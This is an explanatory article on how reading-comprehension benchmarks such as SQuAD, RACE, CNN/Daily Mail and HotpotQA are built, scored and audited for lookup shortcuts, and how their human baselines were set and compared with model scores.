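# Reading-comprehension benchmarks that test inference: how they are designed, how human scores are set, and what gaps between models and people show

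## Reading-comprehension benchmarks and answers found without reading

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts, with questions about them, that researchers use to measure how well a computer program understands what it reads. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, borrowed the format from schools because it can test vocabulary, grammar, background knowledge and reasoning together. Most programs tested today are language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text.

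Benchmark designers usually also test people on some of the questions. The people's score is the human baseline, and the model–human gap is that baseline minus the model's score. Papers often cite a wide gap as a sign that models lack some ability that human readers have, and a closed gap as a sign that they have acquired it. Both conclusions assume that answering the questions requires understanding the text, which was wrong or only partly right for several of the early large benchmarks.

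### Passages, questions and scores

Each item in a benchmark has a passage, a question and a gold label, the answer counted as correct. Formats differ mainly in how the model has to reply. In a cloze question, the model restores a word or name that has been deleted from a sentence. In a span question, it marks part of the passage as the answer. SQuAD, for example, has more than 100,000 span questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Multiple-choice questions offer a short list of answers, free-text questions let the model write its own, and in some recent benchmarks the model judges whether a claim about the text is true or false.

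Random guessing gets, on average, half of true/false claims and a quarter of four-option questions right. Free-text answers are almost impossible to get right by guessing, but someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers agree. Spans copied from the passage are a compromise, and Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, gave ease of marking as one reason for using them. They also defined the two measures that most later span benchmarks adopted, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

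Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to a gold answer and 0 otherwise. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a question has several gold answers, the model's score is its highest F1 against any of them, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues give "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as a typical disagreement between people. Suppose the first is the gold answer and the second is the model's reply. Without "the", the reply has four words, two of which are in the gold answer, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0. The partial credit seems fair here, but F1 measures shared words and not meaning, so a reply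 of "guilty" also gets 0.67 when the gold answer is "not guilty".

### What lies beyond lookup

A short invented passage shows how much questions in any of these formats can differ in what they demand.

> Ruth left the harbour office at ten to six with the permit in her coat. The ferry to Skarvoy had already cast off when she reached the quay. She rang her brother and told him to eat without her. A fisherman lent her a lamp, and she walked back up the hill to the inn.

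"What did the fisherman lend Ruth?" is a lookup question, which the reader answers by finding one name, phrase or sentence in the text and copying it. This question also repeats the words next to the answer.

"Where was Ruth's brother?" is an inferential question, meaning the text implies the answer without stating it. The reader has to make a bridging inference, which supplies a missing link between two sentences. Ruth told her brother to eat without her, so he was expecting her and was presumably in Skarvoy, where the ferry was going. "Why did Ruth tell her brother to eat without her?" requires a causal inference. She had missed the boat and would not arrive in time for the meal, but the passage does not state that this was her reason.

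Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more passages. Suppose a second passage contains the sentence "The Aune family has run the Skarvoy ferry since 1931." To answer "Which family runs the boat that Ruth missed?", the reader must use Ruth's story to identify the boat and the other passage to identify the family.

Psychologists of reading distinguish many kinds of inference. *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen, adapted from Graesser and colleagues, including inferences about characters' goals and emotions, the author's attitude and the moral of the text. According to the theory behind the list, set out in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994), readers draw only some of these inferences under most conditions. Models' scores also differ between finding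 and inferring. *MRCEval* (2025) reported that models of that time extracted facts about single entities well, but even strong ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on relations and events.

A question that calls for an inference can sometimes be answered without making it. Skarvoy is the only place name in Ruth's story, so a program that answers every "where" question with a place name will get the brother's location right. This is a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without the reading or reasoning the question was meant to require. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, acknowledge the same weakness in one of their own examples, which asks where a princess wandered after her escape. A reader who only looks for a place in the passage will find "forest".

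### The CNN/Daily Mail questions

Until 2015, hand-written reading-comprehension datasets were small. MCTest, one of the better known, had 660 children's stories with four questions each, too few to train a neural network. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) automatically generated more than a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the news sites publish with bullet-point summaries. Their software deleted one named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, from a bullet point, and the model had to restore it. They discarded any question whose answer did not occur in the article, so the answer was always an entity named there.

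Hermann and colleagues anticipated one shortcut. Anyone who reads a lot of headlines can complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without the article. To prevent this, they used software to group all mentions of each entity, replace them with a code such as "ent193", and reshuffle the codes every time a model saw the item. They argued that models could then find the answer only in the article, and that performance "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

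Their argument rules out outside knowledge, but it leaves open how much understanding of the article a model needs. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, looked into that by drawing 100 CNN questions at random and sorting them by hand:

- In 13, the words around the gap also stood around an entity in the article, so the answer was self-evident.
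- In 41, exactly one sentence of the article reworded the question.
- In 19, no sentence matched fully, but overlapping words or concepts pointed to the answer.
- Only 2 required the reader to combine several sentences.
- In 8, the software had grouped the entities wrongly, which made the question unanswerable.
- The last 17 were so ambiguous or hard that the researchers doubted a person could answer them with confidence.

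In 54 of the 100 questions, a single sentence repeated or paraphrased the question. Chen and colleagues built a simple classifier with eight hand-made features, such as how often an entity occurs, how early it first appears, and whether the words beside it match the words beside the gap. It scored 67.9% on the CNN test questions, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network in the original paper and 73.6% for a neural network of their own. Removing the feature for matching neighbouring words lowered the classifier's score the most, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the development questions.

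They estimated that 25% of the questions were faulty or close to impossible and put the practical limit on accuracy at about 75%. That limit is uncertain because a random sample of 100 leaves a margin of about eight points either way, the researchers sorted the questions by their own judgement, and a combination of five of their networks scored 77.6%. Lucky guesses explain part of the excess over 75%, since their neural network got 4 of the 25 bad questions in the sample right. The finding that so few questions needed more than one sentence is much more certain, because even a large sampling error would leave the number small.

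### Hiding the passage or the question

Sorting questions by hand is slow and subjective. A faster check is the partial-input test, which hides the passage or the question and measures how often the answer can still be found. Exam researchers used it on people long before anyone used it on machines. Katz and colleagues removed the passages from the reading section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, and reported in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* that undergraduates still scored well above chance. Powers and Wilson (1993) conceded in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* that this happens even with carefully constructed tests.

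Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the test on five machine benchmarks. They trained the same type of model on three versions of each benchmark and compared the scores. The first version was intact. The second was question-only, with random text in place of each passage. Where the model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they scattered the candidate answers through the random text. The third was passage-only, with each passage and its answer kept but the question replaced by one chosen at random. If a model scores nearly as well on a damaged version as on the intact one, it can get most of its score without relating the question to the passage.

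Besides SQuAD and CNN, the audit covered two more cloze sets and one synthetic set. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test, which gives twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book, removes a word from the twenty-first, and offers ten candidates for the missing word. *Who did What* (2016) pairs two news articles on the same event and deletes a person's name from the opening sentence of one of them. Kaushik and Lipton's scores on the natural-language benchmarks were as follows.

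| Benchmark | Model | Intact | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, named entities | Gated-attention reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated-attention reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
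| Who did What | Gated-attention reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of twenty tasks built from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models given only the passage scored at least 50% on fourteen tasks and more than 80% on four. On one task, the passage-only model scored 60%, while the model given both the passage and the question scored 39%. On another, a model given only the question scored 91%, two points below the model given both.

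On the Children's Book Test, models filled in verbs and prepositions slightly better with the twenty sentences of context hidden. Part of the reason is a weak model, since the same memory network scored only 35.0% on named entities, where the gated-attention reader scored 74.9%. But people show a similar pattern. Hill and colleagues tested 15 native English speakers, some with the context and some without. Context raised their accuracy on named entities from 52.0% to 81.6%, but on prepositions only from 67.6% to 70.8%. A missing preposition mostly depends on its own sentence, so skill at reading the rest of the story would not help much.

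SQuAD and CNN came out best on the partial-input test, and Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze sets. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the hand analysis of two years earlier. Matching the words of a question to one sentence in an article uses both the question and the article, so a benchmark made up of lookup questions can pass the partial-input test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) uses synthetic and real datasets to show that some trivial patterns are visible only in the full input. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues looked for such patterns directly. They found that simple rules could solve many of the questions in twelve datasets, using just the first few words of the question and its similarity to parts of the passage.

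According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a high partial-input score proves that a cue exists, but not that a model given the full input relies on it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve large language models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests of knowledge. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning included some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often it showed them recalling facts, ruling out false options or reconstructing the missing question. When a model that tried to reconstruct the question answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on the science set, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat written reasoning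 as soft evidence of what a model does, but it suggests that some partial-input success draws on the skills the tests are meant to measure.

Language models can also answer from what they remember from training, which the reading systems of 2018 largely could not do. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) gave four small open models questions without the passages. They correctly answered between 2% and 6% of the original SQuAD questions and between 36% and 61% of the BoolQ questions, which have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get 50%. Larger models probably remember more. Some designers now check for prior knowledge before release. The annotators for *OKBench* (2025), which draws its questions from recent news, guessed 10% of the answers correctly before reading the article and chose the right option every time afterwards.

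The human scores for these benchmarks were set just as unevenly. Hill and colleagues collected 2,000 answers to a tenth of their test questions, while the human score for *Who did What* comes from two annotators and 100 questions. For CNN, Chen and colleagues estimated that people could score at most 75%, based on judging the questions rather than giving them to test-takers. *NewsQA* (2016) nevertheless cited their analysis to support the claim that the strongest models nearly matched human performance. Designers who claim that their benchmark tests more than lookup therefore need to explain how they kept the questions from being answerable by lookup and how they obtained the human baseline.

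## SQuAD and RACE: crowd-written questions, school exams and two kinds of human score

Paid online workers wrote SQuAD's questions, each about a paragraph in front of them. RACE, built a year later, uses reading exercises that teachers in China had already written for their pupils. The two benchmarks also measure human performance differently, and whether a model has overtaken people often depends on which human score is used.

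### Questions written with the paragraph in view

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on a measure of links between pages. Workers in the United States and Canada spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the workers' own words, and the web page blocked copying from the paragraph.

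These precautions mostly affected the wording. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that every one differed in vocabulary or grammar from the sentence that held its answer, but only 13.6% required the reader to combine sentences or work out what a pronoun referred to. A typical question asks which Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty, and the passage lists "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington" among the current faculty. The researchers' simple statistical model chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time but gave the exact answer only about 40% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in marking where an answer begins and ends, which can make even a lookup question hard.

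### Questions from English exams

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, which they found on three free public websites. They removed duplicates, questions without exactly four options, and questions that depended on a picture, a table or an underlined phrase. This cut about 520,000 questions to 97,687, on 27,933 passages. Teachers had written the options in their own words, so the wording of a right answer did not have to appear in the passage.

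One passage is set in an English village at a time when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. A young woman, Alice Brown, hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford it. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that there is nothing inside. Signs that her future husband put on the envelope have already told her that he is well and has found work. One question asks why she handed the letter back. The option that she had no money for the postage repeats what she told the mailman, but it is wrong. The right option is that she already knew what the letter would tell her, which the passage implies but never gives as her reason. A program that matches words would tend to choose the option about money.

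To find out how common such questions were, Lai and colleagues had online workers sort 500 RACE questions, half from middle-school and half from high-school exams. They used almost the same categories as the hand analysis of the CNN questions, and compared the results with a similar count that *NewsQA* reported for 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Type of question | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | RACE, all | SQuAD |
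|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching: the question repeats words from the passage | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% | 39.8% |
| Paraphrasing: one sentence rewords the question | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 34.3% |
| Reasoning from a single sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning across several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |

In RACE, 59.2% of questions needed either kind of reasoning, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD. The reasoning includes judging an author's attitude, choosing the best summary, and simple arithmetic, such as working out how many hours a park is open between 8 am and 5 pm. The exact percentages are uncertain, since different people labelled the two benchmarks and the workers who labelled RACE got about a quarter of the answers wrong. But labelling errors would have to be very large to explain a nearly threefold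 difference. RACE's language is easier than SQuAD's, because the exams are for pupils learning English as a foreign language.

Models of the time did badly on RACE. The neural network with which Chen and colleagues had scored 73.6% on CNN reached 43.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing and 32.2% for a simple word-matching rule. To the surprise of Lai and colleagues, the network did no better on word-matching questions than on reasoning questions. It seems to have been weak on these exams in general, so its low score is little evidence that inference in particular held it back.

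### One worker's answer against the others'

To set the human score for SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues had more workers answer the questions in the development and test sets, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. Each question then had at least three answers. They treated the second as the human answer and scored it against the others, the gold answers, in the same way they scored a model's answer.

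This human score measures how often workers agree with each other. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building". The first answer lowered the human score, although it was hardly a reading error. The method also puts people at a small disadvantage, because a model's answer can match any of the collected answers, while a worker's answer can match only the other workers' answers.

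Several human scores have been published for the original SQuAD, in which every question is answerable. The 2016 paper and the public leaderboard give figures, and *NewsQA* reported another based on a different method. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) gave 1,000 development questions to three workers each and took the majority answer.

| Measurement | Human answer | Exact match | F1 |
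|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 paper, version 1.0, test questions | One worker | 77.0% | 86.8% |
| 2016 paper, version 1.0, development questions | One worker | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Leaderboard, version 1.1, test questions | One worker | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| *NewsQA* | Different method | 65% | 80.7% |
| Jia and Liang, 1,000 development questions | Majority of three | not reported | 92.6% |

The 2016 paper and the leaderboard both base the human score on a single worker's answer, but the paper used version 1.0 of the data and the leaderboard uses version 1.1. The revision raised the human exact-match score on the test questions by more than five points, although Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that a neural network had scored about the same on both versions. A score based on agreement can shift like this because it depends on which answers the workers gave and how many there are to match. Even within version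 1.0, the human score was 3.3 points higher on the development questions than on the test questions.

SQuAD's designers later accepted that evaluating a single person had probably underestimated human accuracy (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*). By then, two companies had announced that their systems had beaten the human score.

### The parity claims of January 2018

In the first days of 2018, Microsoft's system scored 82.650% exact match on SQuAD and Alibaba's scored 82.440%, compared with a human score of 82.304%. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a story from the news agency Bloomberg, described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material. The test set of version 1.1 has 9,533 questions, so Microsoft's lead over the human score amounted to 33 questions and Alibaba's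 to 13. The human score had changed by much more than either lead between versions of the data.

Alibaba said that a machine had outperformed humans on such a test for the first time, and CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Both companies' systems had beaten the human score only on exact match. GeekWire reported that Rajpurkar congratulated Alibaba on social media and added that humans still led by about 2.5 points on F1. Since people were still ahead on this more lenient measure, the systems probably won on exact match partly because they had learned better than the workers where SQuAD's answers usually start and stop.

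Researchers objected to the headlines. Full Fact quoted Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University as saying that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset and "not the humans' abilities". The workers were encouraged to spend 24 seconds on each answer and earned about six cents for it. In a report carried by Valley News, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the systems "brittle" because small changes to a paragraph led to very bad answers. He said they were even worse at drawing conclusions from two sentences or understanding implied ideas. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a post reproduced by The Next Web, wrote that SQuAD shows that machines can highlight relevant passages. Microsoft had published a similar caution in 2017 from one of its own researchers, who said that matching people on SQuAD would not mean that a system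 could read like a person.

Stephen Merity, a researcher at the software company Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said it was "madness" to call it superhuman. He objected that the systems could not signal when a paragraph did not contain enough information. Every SQuAD question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could always return the most likely-looking phrase without checking whether the text supported it.

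### Distracting sentences

Six months earlier, in July 2017, Jia and Liang had published evidence of the brittleness that Etzioni described. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) wrongly dates their experiment to a few months after the headlines. Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph, chosen to resemble the question without answering it. The extra sentence should make no difference to a system that understands the paragraph.

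They built the sentences in four steps, which their example about a television company illustrates:

1. Software changes the meaning of the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
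3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the changed question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers correct the grammar, and other workers reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

Up to five versions of a sentence could remain after the last step. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried all of them on a model and kept the one that produced its worst answer. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4% on 1,000 questions. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" when the passage included the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

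People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Jia and Liang attribute most of this drop to the scoring, which counts only the worst of up to five results per question. At least one of five groups of people is more likely to make a mistake than a single group. In support of this, when people got a question wrong that they had previously answered correctly, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for models. A second test avoided the problem by adding one approved sentence, chosen at random. People then scored 89.2%, a fall of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged about 47%. On this fairer comparison, the gap between models and people grew from 17 points to more than 42.

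The models were more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence if the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. For one model, a run of four words from the question appeared in the paragraph in 41.5% of successes but only 21.0% of failures. Adding ten-word strings of gibberish, which the software assembled from common words and words in the question, reduced the average F1 of four of the models to 6.7%, although the software had much more information about each model's workings in this test. Together, the results indicate that the systems were largely looking for text that resembled the question.

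Retraining the model on similar added sentences did not solve the problem. It raised the score on the main test from 34.8% to 70.4%, but when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used a new set of false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the old false answers. Its score on ordinary SQuAD questions barely changed, so the leaderboard could not have revealed the weakness. These results come from 2017 systems and are not estimates for later language models.

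### Questions with no answer

SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, addressed the weakness Merity had criticised. Rajpurkar and colleagues kept most of the existing questions and added 53,775 that had no answer in the paragraph. Workers wrote these while looking at the paragraph, which had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer in the text, but a careless reader may offer the Act. A system earns a full point for declining to answer such a question and nothing for any other reply.

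Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the new questions. Of these, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. Another 15 asked for something that the paragraph ruled out, 4 imposed a condition that nothing in the paragraph met, and 24 had no answer implied by the paragraph. The remaining 7 were answerable, so their gold labels were wrong. Recognizing that a question is unanswerable requires closer reading than finding a matching phrase, but it still mostly involves checking one or two sentences.

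The unanswerable questions added in SQuAD 2.0 widened the gap between systems and people. The best of three systems had scored 85.8% F1 on SQuAD 1.1, 5.4 points below people. The same design scored 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, 23.2 points below people, and a program that declined every question would have scored 48.9%. The best system did at least 15 points better when Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the workers' unanswerable questions with software-generated ones, so the workers' questions were evidently much harder to recognize as unanswerable.

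The human baseline for SQuAD 2.0 came from a majority vote. Workers had a minute for each question and could either highlight an answer or mark the question as unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the most common one. They broke ties by preferring an answer to "unanswerable" and a shorter answer to a longer one. This gave 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1 on the test questions. Voting removes many individual slips, so this score is closer than the SQuAD 1.1 score to what a careful reader could achieve. Wrong labels still add some error that no reader could avoid. If unanswerable questions make up about half of the set and 7% of them are mislabelled, a perfect reader would lose around 3.5 points.

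The two SQuAD human scores cannot show whether people found the second version harder. Exact match rose by more than four points and F1 fell by nearly two, but the questions, the number of workers and the scoring all changed between versions. Unanswerable questions get no partial credit, so adding them brings exact match and F1 closer together.

### RACE's ceiling

For RACE, the workers who sorted the 500 questions by type also answered them, scoring 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school questions. The overall score is 73.3% because Lai and colleagues gave the middle-school exams a weight of about a quarter, close to their share of the passages. They doubted that every worker had read the long high-school passages carefully, so they looked for a better estimate of what people could do.

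RACE reports a "ceiling human performance" of 94.5%, which is the share of checked questions that were unambiguous and had a correct answer. The abstract rounds this to 95% and compares it with 43% for models. The ceiling is an estimate of the best score people could get, based on checking the questions, and no group of readers ever obtained it.

The best model in the 2017 paper scored 44.1%, about 50 points below the 94.5% ceiling but only 29 below the workers. Neither human score measures how well an attentive, fluent reader does, which is what most people would want to know. The workers' score is probably too low, since they were sorting questions as well as answering them and earned at most a dollar for a passage with five questions. The ceiling is probably too high, since not every careful reader would get every valid question right.

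Leaderboards have used both human scores. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found the human baseline in 21st place on the public RACE leaderboard, almost 20 points behind the best system. That leaderboard must have used the workers' 73.3%, because a system 20 points above the ceiling would have scored more than 100%. Wizwand's *SOTA Machine Reading Comprehension benchmarks and papers with code*, a website that tracks results, lists "Human Performance (Ceiling)" as the best method on the middle-school questions, at 95.4%.

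### Scores since then

Systems soon exceeded the human scores on SQuAD. According to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*, the best score on the original SQuAD rose from 82.1% at the end of 2017 to 89.9% at the end of 2019. By the time of Tedeschi and colleagues' survey, the best systems were ahead of people by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. The top entry on Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, from June 2021, scored 90.9% exact match and 93.2% F1. In three years, systems had gone from 23 points behind people in F1 to almost four points ahead.

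The top systems on these leaderboards had usually trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same benchmark, so they had learned its conventions as well as its content. General-purpose language models normally answer without that training. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT did 20% worse than the best specialised systems on SQuAD 2.0.

More recent scores come from *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with public weights on RACE and SQuAD 2.0 to check that a faster way of generating answers did not reduce their quality. The scores below are from the standard generation method, without extra training on the benchmarks and, for the Qwen models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

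| Reader | RACE accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.1% | 64.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.3% | 59.8% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 88.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.7% | 59.0% |
| Online workers | 73.3% | 89.5% |
| Human ceiling | 94.5% | none published |

The numbers in the model names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. All six models are small compared with the strongest commercial systems of 2026, but even the smallest beat the workers' score on RACE. The largest Qwen model came within 3.4 points of the ceiling, so RACE is close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Some of the accuracy may be due to contamination, the presence of a benchmark's texts, questions or answers in a model's training data. The exams were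 on public websites before 2017, and the benchmark has been free to download ever since.

On SQuAD 2.0 the same models scored far below people, and Phi-4 scored lower than a program that refused every question would. SQuAD 2.0 rewards short answers copied exactly from the text, so a model loses points if it adds a few words of explanation or offers a reasonable guess, while RACE requires only the letter of an option. The workers on SQuAD 2.0 also knew that every paragraph would have some questions without an answer, and they had a button for declining. The models had an instruction of about 47 tokens, or word fragments, on what kind of reply would count. Because of these differences, the scores don't prove that the models read Wikipedia paragraphs worse than school exams.

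## HotpotQA and MuSiQue: questions that need several passages

To require more inference than SQuAD 2.0 did, other designers split the evidence for each question across several passages. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced 112,779 such questions about pairs of Wikipedia articles. Within a year, two research groups had shown that models could answer many of them from only one article.

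### Questions about two articles

Workers in a pilot study struggled to write sensible multi-hop questions about arbitrary sets of paragraphs, so Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia's links to find related pairs. If the opening paragraph about a band links to the article on its singer, a worker can ask when the singer of that band was born. The reader has to identify the singer, whom Yang and colleagues call the bridge entity, from one article and find the date in the other. They limited bridge entities to hand-picked pages, because articles that link to the same country often have little else in common and workers found little to ask about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol.

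Roughly three in four article pairs came from links. The rest were for comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The software drew both subjects from one of 42 lists of similar things. Yang and colleagues noticed that some comparisons can be answered from a single article. If the question is which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK, the article on Iron Maiden is enough. They therefore had workers write some yes-or-no questions that need both articles, such as whether the two bands are from the same country.

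Workers also marked the sentences that determined the answer. Yang and colleagues used these supporting facts to train models and to score them on whether they found the right evidence as well as the right answer.

HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the model gets the two paragraphs that the worker saw and eight others that a search engine returned because their wording resembled the question. In the full-wiki setting, the model has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

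The designers drew the development and test questions from those their own model could not answer correctly with high confidence. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of them by hand and judged that 92 required combining several facts, 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2 had no answer.

For its human baseline, HotpotQA had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then scored the original workers' answers against the new ones, which gave 91.4% F1. The original workers had written the questions with only the two relevant paragraphs in view, so the score measures how clear the questions were and is weak evidence of how well people read ten mixed paragraphs. The paper's own model scored 59.0% in the distractor setting and 34.4% in the full-wiki setting.

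### When one paragraph is enough

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, opened with a HotpotQA question that looks as if it must take two steps. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve in the Congo, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, was set up to protect. The intended route is as follows:

1. Find the paragraph on the reserve, which gives the animal as the bonobo.
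2. Find the paragraph on the bonobo, which describes it as "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader who looks for an animal with a former name will find the bonobo without needing the paragraph about the reserve. If one of the eight distractors had described an antelope with a former name, the reader would have to check which animal lived in the reserve. Whether a question takes two steps therefore depends as much on the other paragraphs as on its wording.

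To find out how often this happens, Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and returned the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1% F1, compared with 69.8% for the best published system at the time.

They also tested graduate students in natural language processing on 200 bridge questions. Students with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4% F1. Other students, who had the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors but not the other paragraph the questions were meant to require, scored 82.1%, about five points lower. Some students may have already known a few of the answers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the questions need both paragraphs.

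Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what made them answerable:

- 27 did need both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example, where only one paragraph offered the right kind of answer.
- 26 contained more clues than necessary. One asks about an industrialist who founded a named company and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
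- 8 were ordinary one-step questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous gold labels.

Most of the difference between this result and the designers' count of 92 in 100 probably comes from what each team was counting. Yang and colleagues looked at whether the intended reasoning used facts from both paragraphs, while Min and colleagues looked at whether a reader could answer without one of them. The second count is more relevant to what a high score means.

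Comparison questions were better tests of multi-hop reasoning. Min and colleagues used rules to class 45% of them as multi-hop, 36% as possibly multi-hop and 17% as single-hop. Their one-paragraph model scored about 55% F1 on the first two groups, which is close to chance because many of the questions offer two choices.

When Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's eight distractors with paragraphs chosen to fool their one-paragraph model, its score fell from 67.1% to 46.8%. It recovered to 60.1% after they retrained it on similar distractors, so stronger distractors were only a partial fix. The full-wiki setting, where the model must search all of Wikipedia, removes many shortcuts because Wikipedia has many paragraphs about the same type of thing, such as an animal. The model scored only 38.4% there, but much of that drop came from failed search. Given 500 retrieved paragraphs, it scored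 39.1%, and adding the two necessary paragraphs raised this to 53.1%.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their model scored each sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice and 88.0% for the same model on SQuAD. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader should connect the family to the Oberoi Group and the group to Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi also contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Picking a sentence is easier than giving the exact answer, so 57.2% somewhat overstates how many questions a reader could fully answer this way.

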